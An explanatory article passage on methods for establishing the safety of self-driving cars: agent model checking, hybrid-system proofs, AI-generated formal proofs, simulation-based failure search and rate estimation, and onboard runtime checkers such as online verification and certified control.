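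The method's main limitation is that it proves the agent chooses rightly given its beliefs, but not that the outcome is good. Its supporters accept this because nobody can model the real world completely, whereas an agent's program is available in full. The proof also helps after an accident. If investigators know that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be dangerous, they can look for the cause in its beliefs or in the equipment that carried out its commands.

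One case study concerns platoons, in which vehicles on a motorway automatically follow a leader with a human driver. Dennis and her colleagues proved this property of the agent that controls each following vehicle:

If a vehicle wants to join but at no point believes that the leader has confirmed this, it never begins the manoeuvre.

This doesn't guarantee that there is a gap for the vehicle. Using a different model checker that can handle time, they proved that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle ahead of the joining position has already made room. Dennis combines the two results to conclude that no vehicle starts to join before the gap is there. That conclusion also assumes that the vehicle believes it has confirmation only when the leader really sent one, so a forged or garbled message could invalidate it.

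Even a small agent can be slow to check. Dennis describes a cruise control with four possible beliefs, which can combine in 16 ways every time the car acts: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. Checking one property with no assumptions about their order took 32 minutes and 4,906 states. It took 8 minutes and 1,677 states once the researchers assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe. But drivers sometimes accelerate when it is unsafe. When the researchers removed the software's ability to overrule such a driver, the faulty program still passed the check that relied on the assumption. They therefore also monitor such assumptions while the system runs.

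### When a neural network makes the plan

Dennis presents the agent as an alternative to machine learning that links sensor inputs directly to actions. An end-to-end driving model has no list of beliefs and no plans to rank, so this kind of model checking has nothing to search. A developer can use the method only if a separate program makes some of the decisions, such as whether the car may move off while a school bus is signalling. A learned component would still have to recognise the signals.

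More of Platzer's method still applies, because the stopping-car theorem covers every sequence of accelerating and braking that passes the test "?room", even one that a neural network picks. Fulton and Platzer use this to restrict a planner that learns by trial and error. Before each action, a small program removes the options that the theorem doesn't allow, and the planner chooses among the rest. KeYmaera X can derive this program from the model and prove that the two match. The planner may drive slowly or jerkily, but it can't hit the obstacle as long as the model is accurate.

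The guarantee ends when the car's motion stops matching the model. In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, the planner may then choose any action, and in a later version it receives a reward for returning to conditions the model describes. That worked in their experiments, but they have no proof that the car is safe in the meantime.

They also consider a car that has several models when it isn't known which is right. The car may take only the actions that are safe in every model it hasn't ruled out. At 10 metres per second, the stopping car needs 11.4 metres if its brakes deliver 5 m/s² and 14.0 metres if they deliver 4 m/s². It has to use the longer distance until it has ruled out the weaker braking. This method is safe if one of the models is accurate, but with many models there may be few actions left.

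The stopping-car example has one obstacle and two options, but a real planner generates whole paths among dozens of road users. A test for such paths requires a model of how all those road users may move. It also depends on the distances estimated by the perception system.

Researchers have not often applied formal methods to learned components. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers on autonomous robots published from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. Only 31 dealt with systems that had a learned component, although the number per year has been rising since 2018.

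### What cheaper proofs change

Theorem proving has long been rare, partly because it takes experts so much time. CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof that its translation is correct, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

AI has now made such work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). At CompCert's pace, writing that much would have taken people about 13,000 years of work, though a person might have found shorter proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details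 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks.

Nobody has to trust Claude to trust these proofs, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof one of the best uses for language models, because a model that writes nonsense just has to try again. The same should apply to hybrid systems. If a model proposed an invariant for the stopping car, KeYmaera X would not accept a proof based on d ≥ 0 but would accept one based on v² ≤ 2bd. If proofs took little effort to produce, a developer could also prove the controller's properties again for every software release.

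People still have to choose the property. As Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". For the 123 libraries, the property came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Claude proved that the tested parts exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. Programmers want this of almost any software, so nobody had to work out what each library is for. There is no such ready-made property for how a car should respond to school buses or police officers.

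It is also easy to make a mistake when writing a property as a formula. Dennis gives an example about a rescue robot whose battery is too low for any of its plans. In words, the property is that the robot will eventually plan a route to its charger, unless no such route exists. But the printed formula ends with "PlanSet ≠ ∅", which means that the robot has at least one plan. To match the description, it should end with "PlanSet = ∅". A proof checker would still accept a valid proof of the printed formula, because it can't check whether the formula matches what Dennis meant.

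Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck in verification has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but two software projects support their view. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a model of the processor. An AI agent wrote the specifications too, but with human guidance. The company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that its staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human could read and check them.

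An environment model is harder to build for a car than for a software library. In Anthropic's project, the model consisted of a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Engineers design processors to follow a written specification, so a model can match a processor very closely, but no such specification exists for other drivers. An AI could quickly redo the ACAS X proofs for an intruder aircraft that makes new manoeuvres, but someone would first have to decide which manoeuvres the model should allow.

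The physics also has to come from outside the proof. AI could write and verify the code for the stopping car's test, down to the machine instructions. Engineers would still have to measure how hard the car brakes with worn tyres on a wet road, and decide how much worse a road to allow for.

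## What can simulation show?

A simulator can run a car's actual software, even a large neural network, in an artificial world, whereas a proof requires a mathematical model of that software. Testers use simulation to find failures and to estimate how often they would happen on the road. A single avoidable crash is enough to reveal a fault, but estimating the failure rate is harder because the simulator must also produce dangerous situations as often as real traffic does, or the tester must correct for the difference.

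### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system violates a property. Suppose a tester wants to know how a car copes when a slower vehicle cuts in front of it. The search has three steps:

1. Describe the scenario with parameters. Two are enough here: the gap d when the other vehicle cuts in, and the difference in speed w.
2. Run the simulation with some values of d and w, and score the run by how near it came to a violation. The score could be the smallest gap between the vehicles or the robustness of a formula.
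3. Use the scores to choose new values, and repeat until a run violates the property or the computing time runs out.

If the car responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², while the other vehicle keeps its speed, the smallest gap in metres is

d − 0.5w − w²/12

The tester doesn't know this formula and sees only the scores. A run with d = 15 metres and w = 10 metres per second scores 1.7, and one with d = 8 and w = 5 scores 3.4. A genetic algorithm combines parameters from runs with low scores. Combining the speed difference of 10 from the first run with the gap of 8 metres from the second gives a score of −5.3, which means a collision.

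*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that such searches are heuristic and may miss the worst case. When the parameters include the whole path of every nearby vehicle, testers often train a neural network to choose the parameter values.

Some of the crashes that a search finds are unavoidable. Even if the car in the example braked at 8 m/s², it would need a gap of 11.3 metres, so the crash at 8 metres isn't evidence of a fault in its braking. A crash at 12 metres would be evidence of a fault, because braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented it.

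In figures collected by Li and colleagues, the simulated vehicles around the car were at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes found by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. They were at fault in all 1,109 crashes found by another method, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed. Crash counts can also include the same failure many times. A third tool produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct.

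Testers can restrict the search to crashes that the car could have avoided. *ScenePilot* (2026) keeps its scenarios a chosen margin away from the point where a crash becomes physically unavoidable. In its training runs, 38% of scenarios with a margin between 0 and 0.1 ended in a collision, compared with 26% for margins between 0.1 and 0.2.

A test can also be too easy. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. A car that ignores the other passes the test whenever their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. Li and colleagues therefore count a pass only if the car would have failed without changing its speed.

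### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure, since the worst run may depend on something that almost never happens, such as three drivers making mistakes at once. The tester assigns a probability to each disturbance, such as a sensor error or another driver braking suddenly. A program then learns by trial and error which disturbances to apply at each step. It receives a large reward for a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances.

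The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the program can add their logarithms:

log p(run) = log p(step 1) + log p(step 2) + …

Suppose one crash needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The three together have a probability of 1 in a million, so the program prioritizes the first crash, even though its disturbance is rarer than any one of the three. Engineers can then fix the most likely failures first, provided the tester's probabilities are realistic.

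Developers can use failures to improve the software as well as to judge it. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) applies such searches to a learned driving policy. But the total risk can be much greater than the probability of the most likely failure. If that failure has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and a thousand other kinds each have a probability of 10⁻⁸, the others together are a hundred times as likely.

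### Estimating how often failures happen

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and this count typically varies by about its square root. The relative error is therefore about

1 / √(np)

Estimating the probability of failure per run with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If that probability is 10⁻⁶, 100 failures take about 10⁸ runs. At 30 seconds of computing per run, one computer would need about 95 years.

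Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous runs more common. The tester draws each run x from a distribution q(x) instead of the natural distribution p(x), and then counts each failure with the weight p(x)/q(x):

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that fail

Suppose another driver runs a red light in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary runs, and the car then crashes one time in ten. The failure rate is 10⁻⁶. The tester changes the simulation so that the other driver runs the light in half of all runs. To correct for this change, each crash counts as only 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, of a crash. In 1,900 runs, there are about 95 crashes, so the estimated failure rate is 95 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,900, which is again 10⁻⁶. The error is about 10%, the same as with 10⁸ ordinary runs.

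The method can underestimate the failure rate if the tester doesn't know which conditions cause failures. Suppose the software also has a fault that causes a crash in one in a million of the runs in which nobody breaks a rule. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the test has only about 950 runs of this kind, so there is a 99.9% chance that the fault never appears. The tester would then report half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

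Choosing q well is therefore the main difficulty. The cross-entropy method starts with a rough guess for q, keeps the most dangerous runs, adjusts q to make similar runs more likely, and repeats. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the method to problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the sampling distribution q for the traffic around a car. The simulated vehicles drive like people in recorded traffic, except at selected moments when the network may make one of them do something dangerous, such as cut in.

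Most moments in traffic contain no danger, so a network learns little from them. In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network only to cause crashes, and 99.3% of the time steps were not safety-critical. The network learned nothing useful from the full data, but succeeded when they removed those steps and joined up the rest.

They then counted how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

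| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles.

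The speed-up is measured against ordinary traffic in the simulator, not on real roads, so it doesn't depend on whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones. It also leaves out the computing needed to train the network. For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues checked the result with 234 million ordinary runs, which gave 1.58 crashes per ten million. The trained traffic caused 3.2 crashes per thousand runs, and after weighting, this rate matched the ordinary one to within the precision of the test. The same check wasn't feasible on the tracks, where it would have taken 25 million runs. The simulations varied the vehicles and the road layout but not the weather.

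### Probably approximately correct

Sometimes a tester needs only an upper limit on the failure rate. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee gives the tester confidence 1 − δ that the system fails in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. "Approximately" refers to ε, the fraction of failures the guarantee allows, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the sample was misleading.

In the simplest case, the system passes N independent random scenarios without a failure. The formula for miles without a death then gives

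N = ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.1%, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% increases N only from about 3,000 to 13,800, but making ε a thousand times smaller makes N a thousand times larger. If each scenario is a mile long, a limit of 0.1% still allows 1,000 crashes per million miles, about 250 times the human rate in Waymo's cities.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three ways of getting such guarantees for the set of states a system may reach. The three methods are mathematically related, but users should interpret their guarantees differently.

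Researchers have also combined sampling with proof. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) trains a small neural network to predict a scenario's safety score from its parameters. Sampling gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) limit λ on the difference between the prediction and the simulator's score. A verification tool then checks whether the predicted score stays above λ for all parameter values. If it does, then with high confidence the driving system is safe in the simulator in all but at most a fraction ε of scenarios.

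Simulation can't always provide a safety guarantee. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) tested several methods in the simulator CARLA. Two of them certified a car that had to keep its speed between 20 and 60 km/h on a straight road. In a harder case, neither gave a valid guarantee, even with very loose error limits. These certificates also cover only one time step, and a drive has thousands.

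All PAC guarantees assume that the tester's scenarios come from the same distribution as those the car will meet, and that the software doesn't change. The guarantees also limit the average failure rate, not the rate in each situation. A car that hits every cyclist it meets can satisfy a limit of 0.1% if cyclists appear in only one scenario in 2,000.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues that probabilistic guarantees are still the most promising aim for AI in the physical world, because proving safety in every scenario is too hard. It also warns that simulation may underestimate risk if the simulated scenarios differ from real ones.

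### Eight autopilots

Engineers often test the hardest cases and assume that a system that passes them will pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues examined whether this is true of driving software. One test is less critical than another if it allows all the same safe ways of driving and possibly more. They call an autopilot rational if, whenever it passes a test, it also passes every less critical one. They call it determinate if, after passing a test, it would behave the same way when restarted from any point along its path.

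In these tests, the car has to cross or join the path of a vehicle that has priority and is approaching at the speed limit. Another vehicle is stationary further along the car's route. Suppose the car takes time T to reach the point where the paths meet, and is moving at speed V when it gets there. It can safely go first only if the approaching vehicle is at least T times the speed limit away from that point, and the stationary vehicle is far enough beyond it for the car to brake from V to a stop. Increasing either distance makes the test easier.

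Li and colleagues tested four autopilots made of separate modules and four end-to-end models. The table gives failures as a share of test cases:

| Autopilot | Design | Misjudged whether it could go first, at junctions with yield signs | Failed a test easier than one it had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | modular | 55.4% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | modular | 61.2% | none |
| Carla | modular | 47.5% | none |
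| LGSVL | modular | 58.1% | none |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | 65.5% | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) |
| MILE | end-to-end | 60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | end-to-end | 71.5% | 4.2% (merge) |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | could not handle the junction | 4.9% (merge) |

Apollo was also irrationally cautious in 12.7% of merges, where it waited although it could safely have gone.

None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was determinate when braking. In one test, the Carla autopilot approached a crossing at 5 metres per second and safely passed ahead of the other vehicle. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres from the crossing. When the researchers started a new test with exactly these values, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided.

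Li and colleagues conclude that it is impossible at present to guarantee a low enough failure rate, about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate. Their results undermine any argument that an autopilot that passes a test in one case will also be safe in easier cases or at later points on the same path. They also create a problem for importance sampling, which rarely draws runs that look safe, because an irrational autopilot may fail in those runs.

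But a PAC guarantee doesn't require rationality, so if the scenarios are a random sample, the limit on the failure rate holds however strangely the car behaves. Confirming a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour in this way would take 300 million simulated hours without a failure, or about three and a half years on 10,000 computers running at real-time speed. This is possible in principle, but it would be extremely expensive, any change to the software would restart the count, and the result would hold only for the simulator.

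Some of the indeterminacy may also come from how testers describe the car. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. The car covers 26 metres in about a second at that speed, so a delay before the brakes take full effect could explain much of the difference. A car that is already braking doesn't have this delay. If this is the cause, testers could make the results somewhat more predictable by including the state of the brakes in the description.

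The eight autopilots are open systems, not commercial robotaxi software. It is unknown whether a robotaxi company's software is rational, but outsiders with access to it could use the same tests to find out.

### An outside assessment

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a method for testing a car without any knowledge of its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment into a competency test, which resembles a driving exam, and a "driving intelligence test", which estimates the crash rate. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware.

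The competency test covers 14 skills. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. They rated each combination of gap and speed difference by comparing how hard a car would have to brake with how hard human drivers braked. They left out trivial cases, and to avoid failing the car for unavoidable crashes, they also left out cases beyond anything a human driver had managed. The car drives each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

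Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It responded correctly to traffic lights and never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk. When a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did, it collided in 79% of cases. It also collided in 71% of cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. In some of the skills it passed, it was too cautious, which can cause rear-end crashes.

The method attaches a confidence level to each pass, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues put the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. The results for the eight autopilots are a good reason to doubt this assumption.

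For the driving intelligence test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, with importance sampling to make dangerous traffic more common. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million. The test also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck while planning a path around another vehicle. Autoware's developers then fixed this bug. At a junction, the car stopped for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

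The figure of 3.01 depends heavily on the set-up. The precision that Feng and colleagues reported for Autoware on the same urban track implies only about 1.4 crashes per million runs. One rate is per mile and the other per run, and the software version, route and traffic model may all have differed, but chance alone can't explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so their rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

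A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software was also tested on a physical track, using a robotic dummy car and a dummy child, and passed all ten cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Simulated sensors

A result from a simulator may not hold on the road. The simulator can hide a real failure or produce one that would never occur in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared real drives with full simulation and with mixed reality, in which a real car receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs failed:

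| Test | Real drive | Full simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When given the true positions of the obstacles, the modular system passed every run both in reality and in simulation. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The end-to-end system again failed all five runs when the simulation used the real car's movements but kept the simulated camera. It may have done badly with simulated images because it had learned from real ones. The runs were few, and a model car indoors is far from a robotaxi in traffic, but the simulator made the modular system look better than it was and the end-to-end system look worse.

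Learned simulators are designed to close the gap between simulation and reality by generating more realistic images. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of this gap. Of the 179 that aimed to reduce it, 41 used generative methods. Fourteen of these used diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, and six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a scene from recordings.

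Only 61 of the 235 studies compared simulation with reality in more than one way, such as by checking both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. More realistic images don't necessarily make test results more accurate, because a network can react differently to images that look alike, as with the artificial fog of Ghalan and colleagues. The evidence for learned simulators is therefore still mostly about how well they imitate sensor data, and much less about whether a car that passes in simulation would pass on the road.

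Testers can also compare simulators with each other. *SimFusion* (2026) uses several with different levels of detail. When the simulators agree, the result is less likely to come from an error in only one of them, but they may all share the same mistake.

### Simulated people and the choice of scenarios

Simulated road users have to react to the car being tested. If a tester replays recorded traffic and the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded vehicle behind may drive into it. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, they will prevent crashes that real drivers would cause.

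Liu and colleagues simulated drivers who make mistakes. At each moment, a driver had a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted the chances of different errors until the types of crash matched real statistics. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Tuning the simulator to crash data makes this close match less impressive. The match also concerns crashes among human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

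The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Li and colleagues note that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a car on random routes will rarely encounter one. The collision types in the Michigan competency test account for 63% of the crashes in the local county, but those crashes involved human drivers, and a driving system may fail in ways that people don't.

An estimate can also be precise but wrong if the simulation uses the wrong probabilities. In the red-light example, 1,900 runs gave the failure rate to within about 10%. If drivers in another city run red lights three times as often, the car's failure rate there is three times as high, and more runs with the old probabilities would not correct the estimate.

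To trust a very low simulated failure rate, a tester also needs to know how often the simulator misses real failures. Suppose the simulated rate is 10⁻⁶, and the tester repeats 300 random scenarios on a track and gets the same result as the simulator every time. At 95% confidence, the simulator could still miss a failure in up to 1% of scenarios, which is 10,000 times the simulated rate. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁶ would take three million matching tests, as many as testing the car directly would take. Confirming a failure found by a search is much easier, because the tester only has to recreate that one scenario on a track.

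## Can a car be checked while it drives?

A car may meet too many situations for simulation or proof to cover them all in advance. But it is in only one at a time, so an onboard program could check just that one, and check again as the situation changes.

### A planner and a checker

Engineers usually divide this work between two programs. A complex planner (the "doer") proposes each action, and a simpler checker either accepts it or switches to a fallback. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of this design, Simplex, which switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747's, that keeps the aircraft within the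 limits of the earlier design.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rule for switching between a complex controller and a simple one. Engineers define a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions. They then define a smaller recovery region inside it, containing the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller may act only while the system is in the recovery region.

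A checker must therefore ask whether a safe fallback will still exist after the proposed action, not just whether the car is safe now.

For one stationary obstacle, engineers can prove a formula for the recovery region in advance. In traffic, the region depends on what other road users may do, so the car has to compute it while driving.

### Predicting every lawful movement

In online verification, the car checks several times a second that it still has a safe way out. Althoff and Dolan tested an early version on a car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed it further, and TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) describes a system that looks three to six seconds ahead.

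The checker first calculates every place that each road user could reach without breaking the law. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, assume that vehicles have limited acceleration, don't reverse in their lane, stop accelerating at a set speed, and change only into lanes that go in the same direction. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and never exceeds 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h). The stretch of road where it might be grows quickly:

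| Time ahead | Shortest distance travelled | Longest distance travelled | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.5 m | 12.4 m | 5 m |
| 2 seconds | 10 m | 26 m | 16 m |
| 5 seconds | 10 m | 68 m | 58 m |

If a car had to avoid all such stretches for its whole planned path, it could hardly move. The method therefore applies the strict test only to the near future:

1. The planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
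2. The checker finds the last point on the path from which an emergency manoeuvre could still avoid everything the others might lawfully do.
3. It plans that manoeuvre, by braking or by swerving into a free lane, and makes it end in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely.
4. The car follows the proposed path up to that point. If the checker hasn't found a new manoeuvre by then, the car carries out the stored one.

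In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff prove by induction that a car stays safe if every path it accepts comes with a complete emergency manoeuvre. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If the next check fails, the stored manoeuvre is still safe because it already allows for every lawful movement by other road users. Pek and colleagues suggest keeping the manoeuvre in a separate memory so that the car can carry it out even if the main computer fails.

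A gentler manoeuvre takes longer, which gives other road users more time to get in the way. Braking to a stop from 13.9 metres per second at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds, by which time the other car could be anywhere on a 37-metre stretch of road. At 2 m/s², braking takes 7 seconds and the stretch grows to 85 metres. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, because a checker that plans very comfortable stops makes the car too cautious.

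The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so developers can retrain or replace it. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to rank actions such as stopping in the current lane. The checker translates each action into temporal logic, adds the traffic rules, and calculates which states the car could reach while obeying both. If no such state exists at some moment in the next few seconds, the checker discards the action and tries the next one. The calculation overestimates the set of states the car can reach, so an action may pass even though no drivable path exists. The car therefore keeps a fail-safe plan, which it also uses if the model's ranking arrives too late.

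### On the track and in Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff made 127 test runs with a BMW 7-series. For one experiment they wrote a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and steered from side to side. They put a foam car in the BMW's lane, and the checker let the BMW reach about 10 metres per second, then stopped it just short of the foam car. In other runs the BMW swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated car cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The checks in these three experiments took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

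The BMW stayed safe in all 127 runs. Even if the runs had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, so the argument for the method rests mainly on the proof. The runs show that a real car can follow the emergency manoeuvres and that the computer is fast enough.

To find out how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route between Munich and a suburb, then ran the checker on the recordings. On the trip with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6%. They examined each of these by hand:

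| Reason | Situations | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | justified |
| The software had no right-of-way rules | 33 | needless |
| The software failed to find a manoeuvre, although the situation was safe | 14 | needless |
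| A vehicle drove into a parking area that wasn't on the map | 7 | needless |

The trips took 23 minutes on average, so 54 needless interventions would be more than two a minute if each were a separate event. Some were not separate, because a single vehicle caused all seven map failures. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the checker isn't overly cautious. But they count braking caused by uncertain data as justified, and a passenger who saw an empty road might disagree.

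Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* collected other researchers' comments on the Munich group's 2020 paper about the method. John McDermid of the University of York pointed to a figure in which the car would be on an emergency path more than half the time. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected low speeds and stop-go driving, because the car would steer around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they stepped out. The recorded trip suggests that such cases are uncommon, at least when a human is driving, but it can't show how drivers behind the car would have reacted to the extra braking.

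Right-of-way rules would remove most of the needless interventions, but they would also add the assumption that an oncoming driver who has to wait before turning will do so.

### When other people break the law

The guarantee covers only lawful behaviour by other road users, and several of the experts objected to this. The checker partly addresses the objection. When it detects a road user breaking a rule, it stops assuming that this person will obey it. In a simulation by Pek and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed on a red light, and the car had an emergency manoeuvre available that avoided every place the pedestrian could reach.

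This works only if the violation is visible early enough. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line 30 metres away and both cars travel at 13.9 metres per second, they meet in 1.1 seconds. Pek and Althoff point out that after such a crash, the company could prove that the other driver broke the law. McDermid doubts that people would accept "I stuck to my trajectory, it was his fault" from a car that could have avoided the crash.

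The checker could allow for unlawful behaviour from the start, but then it would find no safe plan even for a car waiting at a red light. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex asks where the car should relax the assumption of lawful behaviour. Children may be present where there is no registered school, and he sees no sign that the system can tell children from adults.

### Evidence that the road is clear

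Online verification also makes a more basic assumption, that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. It allows for errors in a pedestrian's measured position, but not for a pedestrian the perception software missed. McDermid warns that if the checker and the planner use the same sensors, the same wrong data may cause errors in both.

Giving the checker its own perception software creates another difficulty. Jackson and colleagues want a checker to be verifiable, tolerant (it doesn't intervene needlessly) and sensitive (it intervenes whenever it has to), and they argue that a conventional checker can't be all three. For example, a checker that uses a laser scanner in falling snow will brake for snowflakes if it reacts to any nearby reflection, but it may miss a motorcycle if it brakes only when a tenth of the reflections are nearby. Software that can tell snow from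 a motorcycle is probably too complex to verify.

Jackson and colleagues' alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult work to the planner. The planner must hand the checker a certificate, which contains the proposed action and sensor readings that show it is safe. To drive on, for example, it selects laser reflections from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each reflection shows that nothing blocked the beam up to that point. The checker then tests three things:

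- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size.

If all three hold, no object both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be standing in the lane within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one beam. The planner may leave out snowflakes, since the remaining points are still close together. If it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, the remaining points have too large a gap between them, and the checker rejects the certificate. To stop the planner from inventing readings, the scanner would sign each one with a code. The laser prototype didn't include this step, but signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds in a separate test.

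The researchers tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The checker let the car drive through the confetti and stopped it for the cables, even after the researchers altered the planner to ignore such obstacles. The checker had 32 lines of code, which they verified by hand, while the software that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines.

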